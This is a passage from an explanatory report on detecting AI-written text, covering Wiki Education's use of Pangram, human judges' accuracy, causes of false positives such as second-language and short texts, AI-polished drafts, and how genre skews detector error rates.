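Researchers including Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro later ran student edits from 2015 onwards through the same detector. In January 2026 Wiki Education reported that Pangram had classified everything from before ChatGPT as human. Its July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), makes a slightly weaker claim, describing the share of flagged articles in that period as "near-zero". Neither result covers human writing from after 2022.

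The staff's month of checking is weaker evidence of who wrote the articles, because it tested whether the sources supported the text, and people also misreport sources. Wiki Education doesn't report the failure rate among unflagged articles, so it is unclear how much the failures add to the case for AI authorship. The organisation now treats a flag as a reason to check a text, not as proof that AI wrote it. If the student can show that the sources support every claim, the text may go back into Wikipedia, regardless of whether AI wrote it.

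The review also can't show how many AI articles Pangram missed. Suppose all 178 flags were right. Pangram then missed about 20 AI articles if it catches 90% of them, or 178 if it catches half. The results can't distinguish these cases because nobody knows the origin of the 2,900 unflagged articles. Wiki Education acknowledges in its July update that it has "no good way" of assessing these misses.

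**False alarms on exercises.** In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education checked its participants' edits almost as they made them. It received 1,406 alerts, of which 314 (22%) were for live articles. Most of the others were for practice pages, where students choose an article, collect sources and plan what to write.

Pangram gave false alarms on some bibliographies, which mix a student's comments with formatted references, and on outlines made of headings, lists and fragments. Wiki Education doesn't report how many, so the error rate can't be calculated. It switched off the alert emails for both exercises and began sending Pangram only the prose, with the formatting removed. A developer who used Pangram's scores as labels without removing the formatting would mislabel some human bibliographies as AI text.

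In a few other cases, students had copied an AI-written section from an existing article to work on it. The text was correctly flagged as AI-written, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the student had used AI to write it. Anyone building a corpus that labels edits by author needs to check whether the text was already on Wikipedia.

Wiki Education emails students when Pangram flags their work. The flag rate in its student programme has fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%, and the organisation credits its guidance for the fall. That is plausible, but warned students may also have learned to rewrite a chatbot's answer until the alerts stop, which would lower the rate too.

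### How well people recognise AI text

Several of these labels depend on a person's judgement, and people vary widely in how well they judge. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had a model write a matching article for each. They paid nine people to judge the articles. Four of them seldom or never used LLMs for writing and judged only the first 60 articles, while the other five often used LLMs for writing or editing and judged all 300.

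| Who judged | Articles | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who seldom write with LLMs, average | 60 | 56.7% | About 52% |
| Five frequent users, average | 60 | 92.7% | 3.3% |
| Five frequent users, majority vote | 300 | 99.3% | 0% |
| The frequent user who caught the fewest | 300 | 59.3% | 2% |
| Pangram's best version | 300 | 99.3% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 300 | 85.3% | 0.7% |

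The inexperienced judges did about as well as chance, but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. They tended to take fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, which would lead them to mislabel human edits on Wikipedia, where a neutral tone is required. The frequent users looked for particular words that models overuse, and for formulaic sentences and endings.

The majority vote was wrong about only one article in the whole study, a miss among the 150 AI articles that accounts for the 99.3% in the table. Individual experts were much less reliable. One caught nearly all the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 16.7% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when o1-pro had instructions to make its writing seem human. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. A corpus that relies on a single expert could have bad labels for a whole model or genre.

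Five opinions at $2 each cost $10 per article, roughly a thousand times what Thai and colleagues paid for each scripted text. That is affordable for a test set of a few hundred texts, but not for a training set as large as EditLens's.

Later studies of human judgement are less encouraging. A 2026 version of Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing cites a 2025 study in which people did no better than chance, and a study of German theses in which they recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. Those figures are close to the results of Russell and colleagues' inexperienced judges. Experience with LLMs seems to matter a great deal, and a label from "a human reviewer" means little without evidence of the reviewer's skill.

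The share of AI tags that are wrong depends on how common AI text is, as well as on the tagger's accuracy. Wikipedia's AI cleanup guide is therefore mistaken in saying that about one in ten of expert users' tags will be wrong because these users are right about 90% of the time. In 1,000 new articles of which 50 are AI-generated, someone with the frequent users' average rates would correctly tag about 46 and wrongly tag about 31 of the 950 human ones, so about 40% of the tags would be wrong. That 5% AI share is realistic, since *TSM-Bench* cites a 2024 estimate of roughly that level for new articles. Volunteers who first search for typical AI phrases will get a smaller share of their tags wrong, because the pages they check contain more AI text.

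The experiment also leaves out the hardest cases, which are human drafts that a model has polished. Every article by a model was generated from scratch, so the results don't show whether experts can recognise such drafts. The experienced readers who ranked edits for Thai and colleagues had an easier task because they could see the original, but their agreement was still only moderate.

### Training one detector on another's labels

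Running an existing detector on millions of Wikipedia edits costs less than hiring expert readers to label them, but a new detector trained on the results learns to reproduce the old one's decisions, including its mistakes. Testing the new detector on labels from the same source won't reveal those mistakes.

Suppose that AI made 200 of 1,000 edits and humans made the other 800. The old detector flags 140 of the AI edits and 8 of the human ones, so it labels 148 edits "AI" and 852 "human". A new detector that copies the old one perfectly will appear to make no errors when tested against these labels, although it misses 30% of the AI edits. A flawless detector will look worse, with an apparent false positive rate of 7% because it flags the 60 AI edits that the old one missed, and an apparent miss rate of 5.4% because it clears the 8 human edits that the old one flagged.

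Detectors' errors also tend to cluster in particular kinds of text, which makes them more harmful in training than scattered errors. For example, Pangram consistently misses Grammarly's smallest corrections, so a classifier trained on Pangram's flags would learn to label those edits as human.

The labels also depend on which detector assigns them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* compares Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that a model had refined. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged 80.1% of them and GPTZero flagged 48.5%. Moving GPTZero's threshold to 0.4 or 0.6 changed its figure by less than one percentage point.

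Human reviewers who see only the texts that a detector flagged may remove some of its false positives, but they can't find the edited texts it missed. They should also review a random sample of unflagged texts, and judge both groups without seeing the detector's scores.

When Pangram flags text in live Wikipedia articles, Wiki Education removes it. A developer who later samples those articles as "human" text and tests Pangram on them will unintentionally underestimate its false positive rate.

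Leftover chatbot codes can identify some LLM edits without a detector. A developer could remove the codes from these edits and count how many their detector misses. This would measure the detector's false negative rate on carelessly pasted text, but not on text that people had revised.

### Recording a paste as it happens

Wikipedia's visual editor can now detect some AI text when people paste it in. Its general Paste Check responds when people paste text from elsewhere. *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*, a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, describes a version for text copied from chatbots. This version checks for hidden data that chatbots attach to copied text and does not analyse the wording. The English Wikipedia switched it on by default on 24 September 2026, and the other languages followed on 8 October.

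The hidden data changes as companies update their products. After an investigation in November 2024, Wikimedia's developers judged it too unstable to use. They later found that popular chatbots still attached it, and decided that a check based on it was worth having despite known gaps. In early tests, the check detected text from Claude that was selected and copied by hand, but not text copied with Claude's copy button. It detected Gemini text copied either way. One tester on a phone found that pasting from the clipboard in the usual way didn't trigger the check.

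The general Paste Check tags the published edit to show that the warning appeared. If the chatbot version does the same, researchers building corpora will have dated examples from real editors, with labels that don't depend on style. These could include lightly corrected drafts, which word lists and volunteers tend to miss.

Such a tag would still not separate AI-edited from AI-generated text, because the same warning can appear whether someone pastes in a chatbot's essay or their own paragraph after a chatbot corrected two commas. Some people will also delete or retype the text when they see the warning, and their edits will carry no useful tag. The planned survey of people who keep the text could help if it asks what the chatbot did, but the developers had not yet settled the survey's options when they wrote the task.

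## Why human writing gets flagged

A detector that rarely flags human writing can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags if few of the texts it checks are AI-edited. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI-edited essays and has a false positive rate of 1%. If 5% of the essays are AI-edited, the detector correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about one flag in six is a mistake. If only 1% are AI-edited, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 99, so more than half of its flags are mistakes.

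In general:

precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of essays that are AI-edited, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. When p and f are both 1%, raising recall from 90% to 100% improves precision only from 48% to 50%. Keeping recall at 90% and cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% improves precision to 90%.

This arithmetic assumes the same false positive rate for all human writers, but false positives tend to fall on particular kinds of writing. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 human essays are by people whose style the detector often mistakes for AI, and it flags 11% of theirs but only 0.44% of the rest. It still makes 95 mistakes, but 55 of them are on essays by this small group. Checking a second essay won't reliably clear these people. At a rate of 1%, one writer in 10,000 would be wrongly flagged twice in a row, but at 11% about one in 80 would be.

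Some apparent false positives are correct flags on text mislabelled as human. Real false positives have several causes, some of which affect older detectors much more than current ones.

### Predictable and formulaic prose

A predictability detector flags text that a language model can easily predict, and people often write such text. In "Please find attached the minutes of our last meeting", nearly every word is easy to predict from the ones before it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, cites a 2023 study in which detectors were especially likely to flag the literature reviews in academic papers. It suggests that the reason is their formal, formulaic style, but this is only a presumption.

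Trained classifiers respond to habits of style instead. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch lists some, including the word "delve", frequent em dashes, ideas in groups of three and questions the writer immediately answers. Models learned these habits from people, so many human writers have them too. A detector weighs patterns across the whole text, so a single dash shouldn't be enough to get it flagged.

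Text with more academic vocabulary also tends to get higher scores. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35 between detector scores and the share of long or typically academic words in recent abstracts. But these figures pool human abstracts with versions that Gemini rewrote, so they may partly reflect Gemini's tendency to use such words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Formal prose alone evidently doesn't trigger these two detectors often, although with 306 texts the true false positive rate could still be about 1%.

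Autistic writers have reported being falsely accused of using AI and suspect that their style is the reason. Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested this in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* by running about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they used only posts of over 300 words and cut each to 300, it flagged 1.7% and 1.2%.

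Predictability can't explain the gap. More predictable posts got higher scores, as expected, but posts from the autism forums were, on average, slightly less predictable than the others. Where someone posts is only a rough guide to whether they are autistic, and the detector is seven years old. The result is a good reason to test current detectors on autistic people's writing, but it is weak evidence about how those detectors behave.

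### Famous texts

In 2023 GPTZero classified the US Constitution as AI-written. GPTZero's founder, Edward Tian, explained to Ars Technica, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the Constitution appears repeatedly in the training data of many language models. A model that has memorised a text gives each next word a probability close to 1. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the log-perplexity would be only 0.11, which would be strong evidence of AI under a detector based on predictability. In late 2022, a detector also classified a passage from science blogger Janelle Shane's 2019 book as machine-written, with 98.7% confidence.

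*Moby-Dick*, published in 1851, is a more puzzling case. For *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, Brinsa (2026) ran the novel through Pangram in blocks, because it couldn't be submitted whole. When the results were added up, Pangram had classified 44% of the book as AI. The exact figure depends on how Brinsa divided the text, but no way of dividing it should produce so many errors.

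Memorisation is a poor explanation for this result. Pangram is mainly a trained classifier, and novels labelled as human in its training data should make it more likely to classify Melville's writing as human. GPTZero also stopped relying on predictability in autumn 2023. The result is hard to reconcile with the 0.01% false positive rate that Emi and Spero measured on books in 2024, though Pangram's detector has changed since then.

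Memorisation could still mislead a classifier in one way. If a mirror prompt supplies the opening of a famous book, the model might recite the real next sentences, which would then enter the training set with an AI label. This is only a guess, but comparing *Moby-Dick* with a forgotten sea novel from the same decade would show whether fame matters.

Memorisation can also distort the threshold of a predictability detector. If the detector's language model has memorised some of the old news articles that developers use for calibration, those articles look more AI-like than new human writing. The developers then have to set a stricter threshold to avoid flagging them. In use, the detector wrongly flags less human writing than intended but misses more AI text.

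### Second-language writing

The best-known evidence of bias in detectors comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61%, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025). The same detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged were more predictable than the rest, which suggested that detectors penalise writers with a limited range of expression.

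Later detectors did much better on the same 91 essays. After an update in October 2023, GPTZero flagged seven, or one if "possible AI content" doesn't count as a flag. Pangram flagged none in 2024, which Emi and Spero attribute to its training data, drawn from a pool that included 165,000 texts by second-language writers. Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. The Pangram results come from the company's own tests, but the samples are large enough to show that the 2023 figure no longer applies to every detector.

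Another weakness of the 2023 comparison is that the two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as in language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing each manuscript before and after a native speaker corrected it. An editing company supplied both versions of 135,389 documents by non-native writers. The table shows false positive rates for six of their 13 detectors on the documents from 2018 to 2022.

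| Detector | Before human editing | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Correction by a native speaker reduced false positives on second-language writing for MAGE and RADAR, which are trained classifiers, but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+. This suggests that second-language style is not the general cause of false positives. The increase is probably because editors replace unusual phrases with common ones, which makes the text easier to predict. With Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, non-native writers who pay for human editing may be more likely to be falsely accused.

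The changes are more informative than the rates. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 for all, so a rate of 100% mainly shows that 0.5 was the wrong threshold for that detector. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different sizes for the changes, though the rates for the four detectors just named change in the same directions. One of the three authors works for the editing company. The study also has no manuscripts by native speakers and no commercial detectors, so it can't show how large the gap between native and non-native writers is today.

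### Short texts

A detector that averages evidence over a text can flag short human texts more often than long ones, because an average over fewer tokens varies more. For example, the tokens in one person's writing might have an average surprise of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 3, and a detector might flag texts whose average is below 2.7. The average over L tokens has a standard deviation of about 3/√L. For a 400-token text, this is 0.15, so the threshold is two standard deviations below the writer's average and the detector flags about 2% of such texts. For a 25-token text, it is 0.6, so the threshold is only half a standard deviation below and the detector flags about 31%.

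Length can also shift the average itself. The opening words of a text are harder to predict because little comes before them, and they make up a larger share of a short text. This may be why the plain log-likelihood score in an earlier example flagged fewer human texts when they were only ten tokens long.

Developers can set a stricter threshold for short texts, but then the detector misses more AI writing. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* tested its new detector, CPD, on the beginnings of long documents. At a false positive rate of 5%, CPD caught 39.9% of the AI texts when given their first 64 tokens and 80.1% when given their first 256.

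Many companies therefore recommend a minimum length. For Turnitin, a detector widely used in schools and universities, it is 300 words. Turnitin reported that its false positive rates for native and non-native writers differed significantly only below this length. A minimum doesn't entirely remove the effect of length, though. All the Reddit posts in Chambers and Kelley's first experiment had at least 1,000 characters, and the shorter ones still tended to get higher AI scores. A minimum also rules out a lot of everyday writing, including the 37-word hotel review.

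### Gaps in the human samples, and how developers search for them

A classifier has to extrapolate to kinds of human writing that are missing from its training data. If all the formal business writing in that data came from models, the classifier may treat formality as a sign of AI. Emi and Spero tested this by leaving email out of their training set. Their first classifier wrongly flagged 6.6% of the Enron emails, the highest rate among ten kinds of text. A later version, trained on most of the emails, made no errors on 1,000 that they had held out.

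Predictability detectors can also flag human writing when it differs from the texts used to set their threshold. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* set CPD's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on English writing, then applied it to other languages. The false positive rate on Spanish was 11.8%. CPD still separated human from AI texts in Spanish better than the other detectors in the comparison, so the threshold was a large part of the problem.

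Emi and Spero found that adding randomly chosen human text to the training data soon stops helping. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each kind of text and stayed below 98% even with a million examples in total. They think most of the texts were too easy. A classifier learns almost nothing more from a text that it already classifies correctly and with confidence.

Emi and Spero's solution is hard negative mining, a search for human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI, which they combine with mirrors. They started with about 28 million human texts and set 4 million aside for measuring errors. Each round of the search added at most 80,000 false positives to the training set, with no more than 10,000 for each kind of text, and the rounds continued until the classifier stopped improving.

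At the first classifier's error rates, 80,000 random human texts would include only about 1,300 that it got wrong. A search of 24 million would find about 400,000, enough for every text the developers add to be a difficult one. The false positive rate fell from 1.81% to 0.02% on reviews and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. The classifier had never seen the texts used to measure these rates, so it hadn't just memorised the difficult ones. Searching other kinds of text for difficult examples also lowered the false positive rate on email before the training set included any email. The report gives the resulting rate as 0.8% in its text but zero in its table.

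Mining can find the detector's mistakes only on writing that the developers have collected. Their pool had 15 million reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few to mine, although students are among the people most likely to be accused of using AI. Emi and Spero write that performance on student writing did not change, but their table shows the false positive rate falling from 0.75% to 0.04%. They expect more student writing to improve the detector.

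The method also depends on the "human" labels being right, because a correct flag on a mislabelled text looks like a false positive. Suppose 0.01% of the 24 million "human" texts are really AI-generated, and the classifier catches 95% of them. In the first round, these 2,280 texts are mixed in with 400,000 real false positives. Once the false positive rate has fallen to 0.02%, only about 4,800 real false positives remain, so nearly a third of the texts the search finds are AI-generated. Adding them to the training set as human would teach the classifier to miss AI text. Emi and Spero avoid most of this risk by using only text from 2021 or earlier, but then the search can't find mistakes on newer kinds of human writing.

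### Human drafts that a model has corrected

Better training can't settle how a detector should treat a person's own draft after a model has corrected it. Saha and Feizi (2025) built the APT-Eval dataset to study this in *Almost AI, Almost Human*. Five models polished 300 human texts, 50 from each of six genres. Some prompts asked for "extremely minor", "minor", "slightly major" or "major" polishing, and others asked the model to change a set percentage of the words, from 1% to 75%. The dataset keeps the 14,713 polished texts whose meaning stayed close enough to the original.

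In one example, a blogger writes about a new house and two films. GPT-4o's "extremely minor" polish adds some commas, capitalises "Wednesday", corrects "then i expected" and puts asterisks around the film titles, as chatbots do for italics. Most people would probably still call the post the blogger's own writing. A classifier could detect the asterisks without detecting anything about the prose.

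Many detectors flagged such texts far more often than the originals. After "extremely minor" edits by Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, ZeroGPT flagged 32.3% of the texts, Pangram 42.6% and GPTZero 64.7%. But these figures overstate how often users of the commercial detectors would have seen a flag. Saha and Feizi chose each detector's threshold to maximize accuracy on 300 human and 300 AI texts. The threshold was 3% for GPTZero and 1% for Pangram, so a text that Pangram scored at 2%, which most users would read as human, counted as AI.

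Llama 2 often changed much more than it should have in its "extremely minor" versions. Only 196 of the 300 stayed close enough to the original meaning, compared with at least 293 for each of the other models. Saha and Feizi suggest that detectors flag Llama 2's edits more often because newer models write more like people, but heavier editing could explain at least part of the difference.

Several detectors flagged about the same share of texts however much editing was requested. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts edited with a prompt to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% with a prompt to change 75%.

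The published false positive rates on the untouched human texts may be too low. GLTR, an older detector based on word predictability, has a stated rate of 6.83%. That can't be a share of the 300 human texts, because it would be 20.5 texts, but it matches 41 of all 600 texts. The other detectors' rates fit the same pattern. Saha and Feizi therefore probably divided by 600 instead of 300, which would make GLTR's real rate about 13.7%. That is still far below the 40.9% it flagged after GPT-4o's "extremely minor" edits, so the main finding still holds.

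**One flag, two readings.** As with the teacher who allows AI editing, whether such a flag is an error depends on the rule. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* had Gemini 3 Flash refine the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 197 of the refined versions, and the same result has two readings:

| Rule | 197 flagged abstracts | 109 abstracts not flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
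| No AI use allowed | Correct | Missed | 35.6% false negatives |
| AI editing allowed, AI generation forbidden | Wrongly flagged | Correct | 64.4% false positives |

GPTZero flagged fewer of them, so its false negative rate is 62.4% under the first rule and its false positive rate is 37.6% under the second. At least on these texts, it is therefore the worse detector for a journal that bans AI and the better one for a university that allows polishing.

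The prompt for these edits asked Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, and didn't limit it to grammar. The paper calls the edits light and treats them as a stand-in for the help that many guidelines allow, which is generous. The results are good evidence that Pangram often flags a human abstract that Gemini has rewritten, but they don't show how often it flags one with only the punctuation corrected.

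The researchers also ran the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that rewrites text to get it past detectors. Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 5% of them. A university that relies on these flags would therefore catch more students who openly polish their own work than students who disguise a chatbot's work. The researchers didn't check whether the humanised abstracts still made scientific sense.

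Some detectors try to determine who wrote the first draft, even if a model edited it later. CPD scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the preceding token, to measure how much the earlier text helped predict it. It then subtracts the help expected under the model's predictions. Higher totals suggest an AI draft.

In a test from November 2026, *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* applied CPD to 936 human drafts from GEN, the corpus by Shan and colleagues, before and after AI editing. The edited drafts still counted as human. With a false positive rate of 5% on the original drafts, CPD caught 79.1% of a fixed set of AI-generated texts. When the drafts had edit ratios of 60% to 80%, it caught only 52.4% of the same set. Editing had moved the drafts closer to the AI-generated texts, so CPD needed a stricter threshold to avoid flagging too many drafts.

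Another experiment in the same paper changes only the labels on HART, a corpus of human texts, AI texts, AI-edited human drafts, and AI drafts that a person, model or tool has made to sound more human. When the labels showed who wrote the draft, the detector CPD had an AUROC of 89.2%, the best of eight detectors. Its AUROC fell to 65.5%, the worst of the eight, when the same texts and scores were grouped by whether the final wording was human or AI.

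### What a flag costs the writer

In October 2026, NPR reported on Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample as AI. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. The client paid for the sample but hired someone else, and told NPR that the choice was based on experience and fit. McGraw believes the flags are why she wasn't hired.

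Detectors can share the same weaknesses, so several of them may wrongly flag the same human text. In the 2023 test on 91 TOEFL essays, seven detectors had an average false positive rate of 61%. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed in flagging about three essays, but all seven flagged the same 18. Agreement between three or four detectors that react to the same habits of style therefore provides little more evidence than one detector's result.

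Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that its detector can make mistakes, particularly when there isn't much text. The evidence on short texts supports this, but it doesn't explain what happened to McGraw, because the report doesn't say which detectors the client used or how long the sample was. It also offers little help to someone whose long text was wrongly flagged. Emi and Spero's report advises against treating a flag as sufficient evidence of misconduct.

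McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions, has given up the em dashes she learned to use at journalism school, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping to seem more human. She can't know whether this helps, since nobody told her what triggered the flags. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns that an author can lose a contract and a reputation because of a false positive. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, thinks some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the results, but that editors should reject a suspicious submission without accusing the writer. An innocent writer would then keep their reputation but still lose the sale.

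## How sorting by genre and writing task changes the results

Suppose 80% of the human texts in a test set are news articles and 20% are research abstracts, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the news and 2% of the abstracts. Its overall false positive rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%. If 90% of the texts that a journal editor checks are abstracts and the rest are news, the editor's rate is 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2%, or 1.81%. That is nearly four times the published figure, although the detector is the same. In general:

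overall false positive rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each w is one genre's share of the human texts, and each f is the false positive rate on that genre. Readers can calculate the total false positive rate for their own mix of texts from the separate rates, but not from the 0.48%.

An overall rate can also rank two detectors in the wrong order. A second detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of the texts in each genre would have a higher overall rate on this test set, but it would wrongly flag only a third as many texts for the journal editor.

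The share of AI texts that a detector catches also varies by genre, and the hardest genre can differ between detectors. *How Short Is Too Short?* applies one threshold to news, Amazon reviews and Wikipedia text. On 200-token texts, Binoculars caught 85% of the AI reviews but only 42% of the AI news and 34% of the AI Wikipedia text. A plain log-likelihood score caught more of the news (54%) and Wikipedia text (46%) but only 26% of the reviews.

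### Genre as a misleading cue

Some of these differences come from the writing itself, since formulaic prose is easier to predict. Others come from the corpus. Here is an invented training set in which most of the human texts are news and most of the AI texts are essays:

| | News | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 900 | 100 |
| AI-generated | 100 | 900 |

A classifier can be right about 90% of these texts by flagging every essay and no news, without learning anything about authorship. A test set with the same mix won't reveal the problem. The overall false positive rate will be 10%, but the rate will be 0% on news and 100% on essays. On a test set with equal numbers of human news, AI news, human essays and AI essays, accuracy would drop to 50%.

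The source of a text can also reveal its label. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) built a corpus of 1,882 Russian documents and fitted a classifier that used only each document's source. The median AUROC was 1.0, because such corpora take their human texts from publications and their AI texts from models. Real detectors can use the source if a publication has a recognisable layout or house style, though this result doesn't prove that they do. In one case, removing the emphasis markers left the wording unchanged but altered which lines the software counted as headings, and this changed a confident AI verdict to a human one.

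Something similar seems to happen on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sets its detector's thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text but finds higher rates on the web pages it uses as human controls. The false positives cluster on particular websites, so page templates may be triggering the detector. Some of those pages may really contain AI text, but that wouldn't easily explain the clustering.

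Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, looked for such cues inside a detector. They trained one on student essays, then searched its nearly 37,000 intermediate units for those that responded most strongly to topic words in both human and AI essays. These units track an essay's topic, which should be irrelevant to whether a human or an AI wrote it. Switching off about 20 of them raised accuracy on unseen text by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the detector had been relying on topic to some extent. But accuracy on the hardest of the five test sets was still 66%, so either many misleading cues remained or the detector had learned too few useful ones.

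Researchers disagree about how much of the evidence of AI authorship carries over from one genre to another. *Represented but misread* (2026) trains probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on German chat messages, local news and textbook summaries. It finds that properties that mark AI text in one of these genres can mark human text in another. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* instead finds that probes trained on different datasets rely on much the same direction in the model's activations. The German corpora are small, with news from only 14 articles and chat messages cut off after 25 words, so those probes may have picked up accidents of the sample. The linear probing study had 1,500 training texts for each of 16 settings, so its evidence for a partly shared signal is stronger, but it doesn't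 rule out that the signal could reverse in genres as informal as chat.

### GEN: which features hold across genres

GEN, which Shan and colleagues published in August 2026, allows a direct comparison of genres because every model in it wrote in all five. It has 4,998 human texts, about 1,000 from each genre: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, arXiv abstracts, answers to questions on Reddit, and Reddit stories. Eight open models generated another 39,916 texts.

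The three largest models also edited 200 human drafts from each genre. Each model edited every draft with 31 prompts at three target amounts of editing, which produced 279 edited versions per draft. The team used 20 of the 1,000 drafts to train and test classifiers, and analysed the 273,420 edits of the other 980.

Three of GEN's 14 features need definitions. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Lexical density is the share of content words, as opposed to words like "the" and "of". Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its word use:

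entropy = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the text's words that are w. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its lexical diversity is 0.8, and its entropy is 1.92. Changing the second "the" to "a" raises the diversity to 1 and the entropy to 2.32, and leaves the lexical density at 0.6.

In GEN as a whole, Shan and colleagues found that AI-generated text averaged two standard deviations higher than human text in lexical diversity and one standard deviation higher in entropy. Long texts repeat more words, so a difference in length could produce a difference in diversity. To check for this, the team split the corpus into four length bands and trained a classifier on each. Lexical diversity was the most useful feature in all four.

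The next table shows how well a classifier separated human from generated text within each genre. The team measured how useful a feature was by shuffling its values and seeing how much accuracy fell.

| Genre | Accuracy | Three most useful features |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | 92.6% | Lexical diversity, word count, share of long words |
| Reddit answers | 92.7% | Lexical density, lexical diversity, unevenness of word use |
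| Reddit stories | 95.8% | Lexical diversity, unevenness of word use, share of consonants |
| WikiHow guides | 95.7% | Lexical density, entropy, lexical diversity |
| Wikipedia articles | 93.0% | Lexical diversity, entropy, unevenness of word use |

Lexical diversity is the only feature that ranks near the top in every genre. Entropy added almost nothing for abstracts or stories, although it was among the five most useful features for each of the eight models and Shan and colleagues describe it, too, as part of a consistent footprint. Lexical density was the best feature for Reddit answers and WikiHow guides but nearly useless in the other three genres. A classifier trained only on Reddit answers would therefore rely heavily on a feature that hardly helps with Wikipedia.

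The team also left out one genre at a time and found that entropy and lexical diversity stayed near the top of the rankings. This doesn't establish that both features are useful in every genre, because each ranking still pools four genres, and a feature can rank highly overall while being useless in one of them. The team reported rankings but not accuracy for this experiment, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would do on a genre missing from its training data.

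The low score for abstracts may have little to do with genre, because the writing task differs too. The Wikipedia prompt supplies a title and asks for an article, while the arXiv prompt supplies the real abstract and asks the model to rephrase it. By the definitions used here, these "generated" abstracts are therefore AI-edited. Accuracy on text from GPT-OSS 120B, the hardest model to detect, was 84.2% for abstracts and 95.7% for stories. Some of that gap probably comes from the difference between rephrasing and writing from scratch.

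On these 14 features, edited text is not just a weaker form of generated text. Entropy is higher in generated text than in human text, but editing lowered it slightly on average. Heavier edits looked more like generated text only up to a point. A classifier trained to separate human from generated text, with about 93% accuracy, flagged 8.5% of edits as generated at edit ratios of up to 20%. That share rose to 32.4% at ratios between 60% and 80%, then fell to 26.5% for the heaviest edits. In every range, the classifier labelled more than two thirds of the edits as human. A second classifier, trained on human, edited and generated text, mistook 31.9% of edited texts for human and only 5.5% for generated.

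A likely reason is that an editing model starts with the writer's material. It usually keeps the subject and many of the key terms, and the prompt decides whether the text grows or shrinks. Shorter texts tend to have lower entropy because they have room for fewer different words. In GEN, prompts that asked for concision lowered entropy and prompts that asked for more detail raised it. The genres differ in the same way. The changes below are in Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes:

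| Genre | Word count | Entropy | Lexical diversity | Lexical density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | +0.50 | +0.69 | +0.39 | +0.19 |
| Reddit answers | −0.43 | −0.29 | +0.62 | +1.04 |
| Reddit stories | −0.15 | +0.01 | +0.35 | +0.45 |
| WikiHow guides | −0.53 | −0.03 | +0.75 | +0.95 |
| Wikipedia articles | −0.47 | −0.31 | +0.52 | −0.56 |

Abstracts were the only genre that grew longer and the only one in which entropy clearly rose. The overall fall in entropy that Shan and colleagues report (−0.28) therefore does not hold for every genre.

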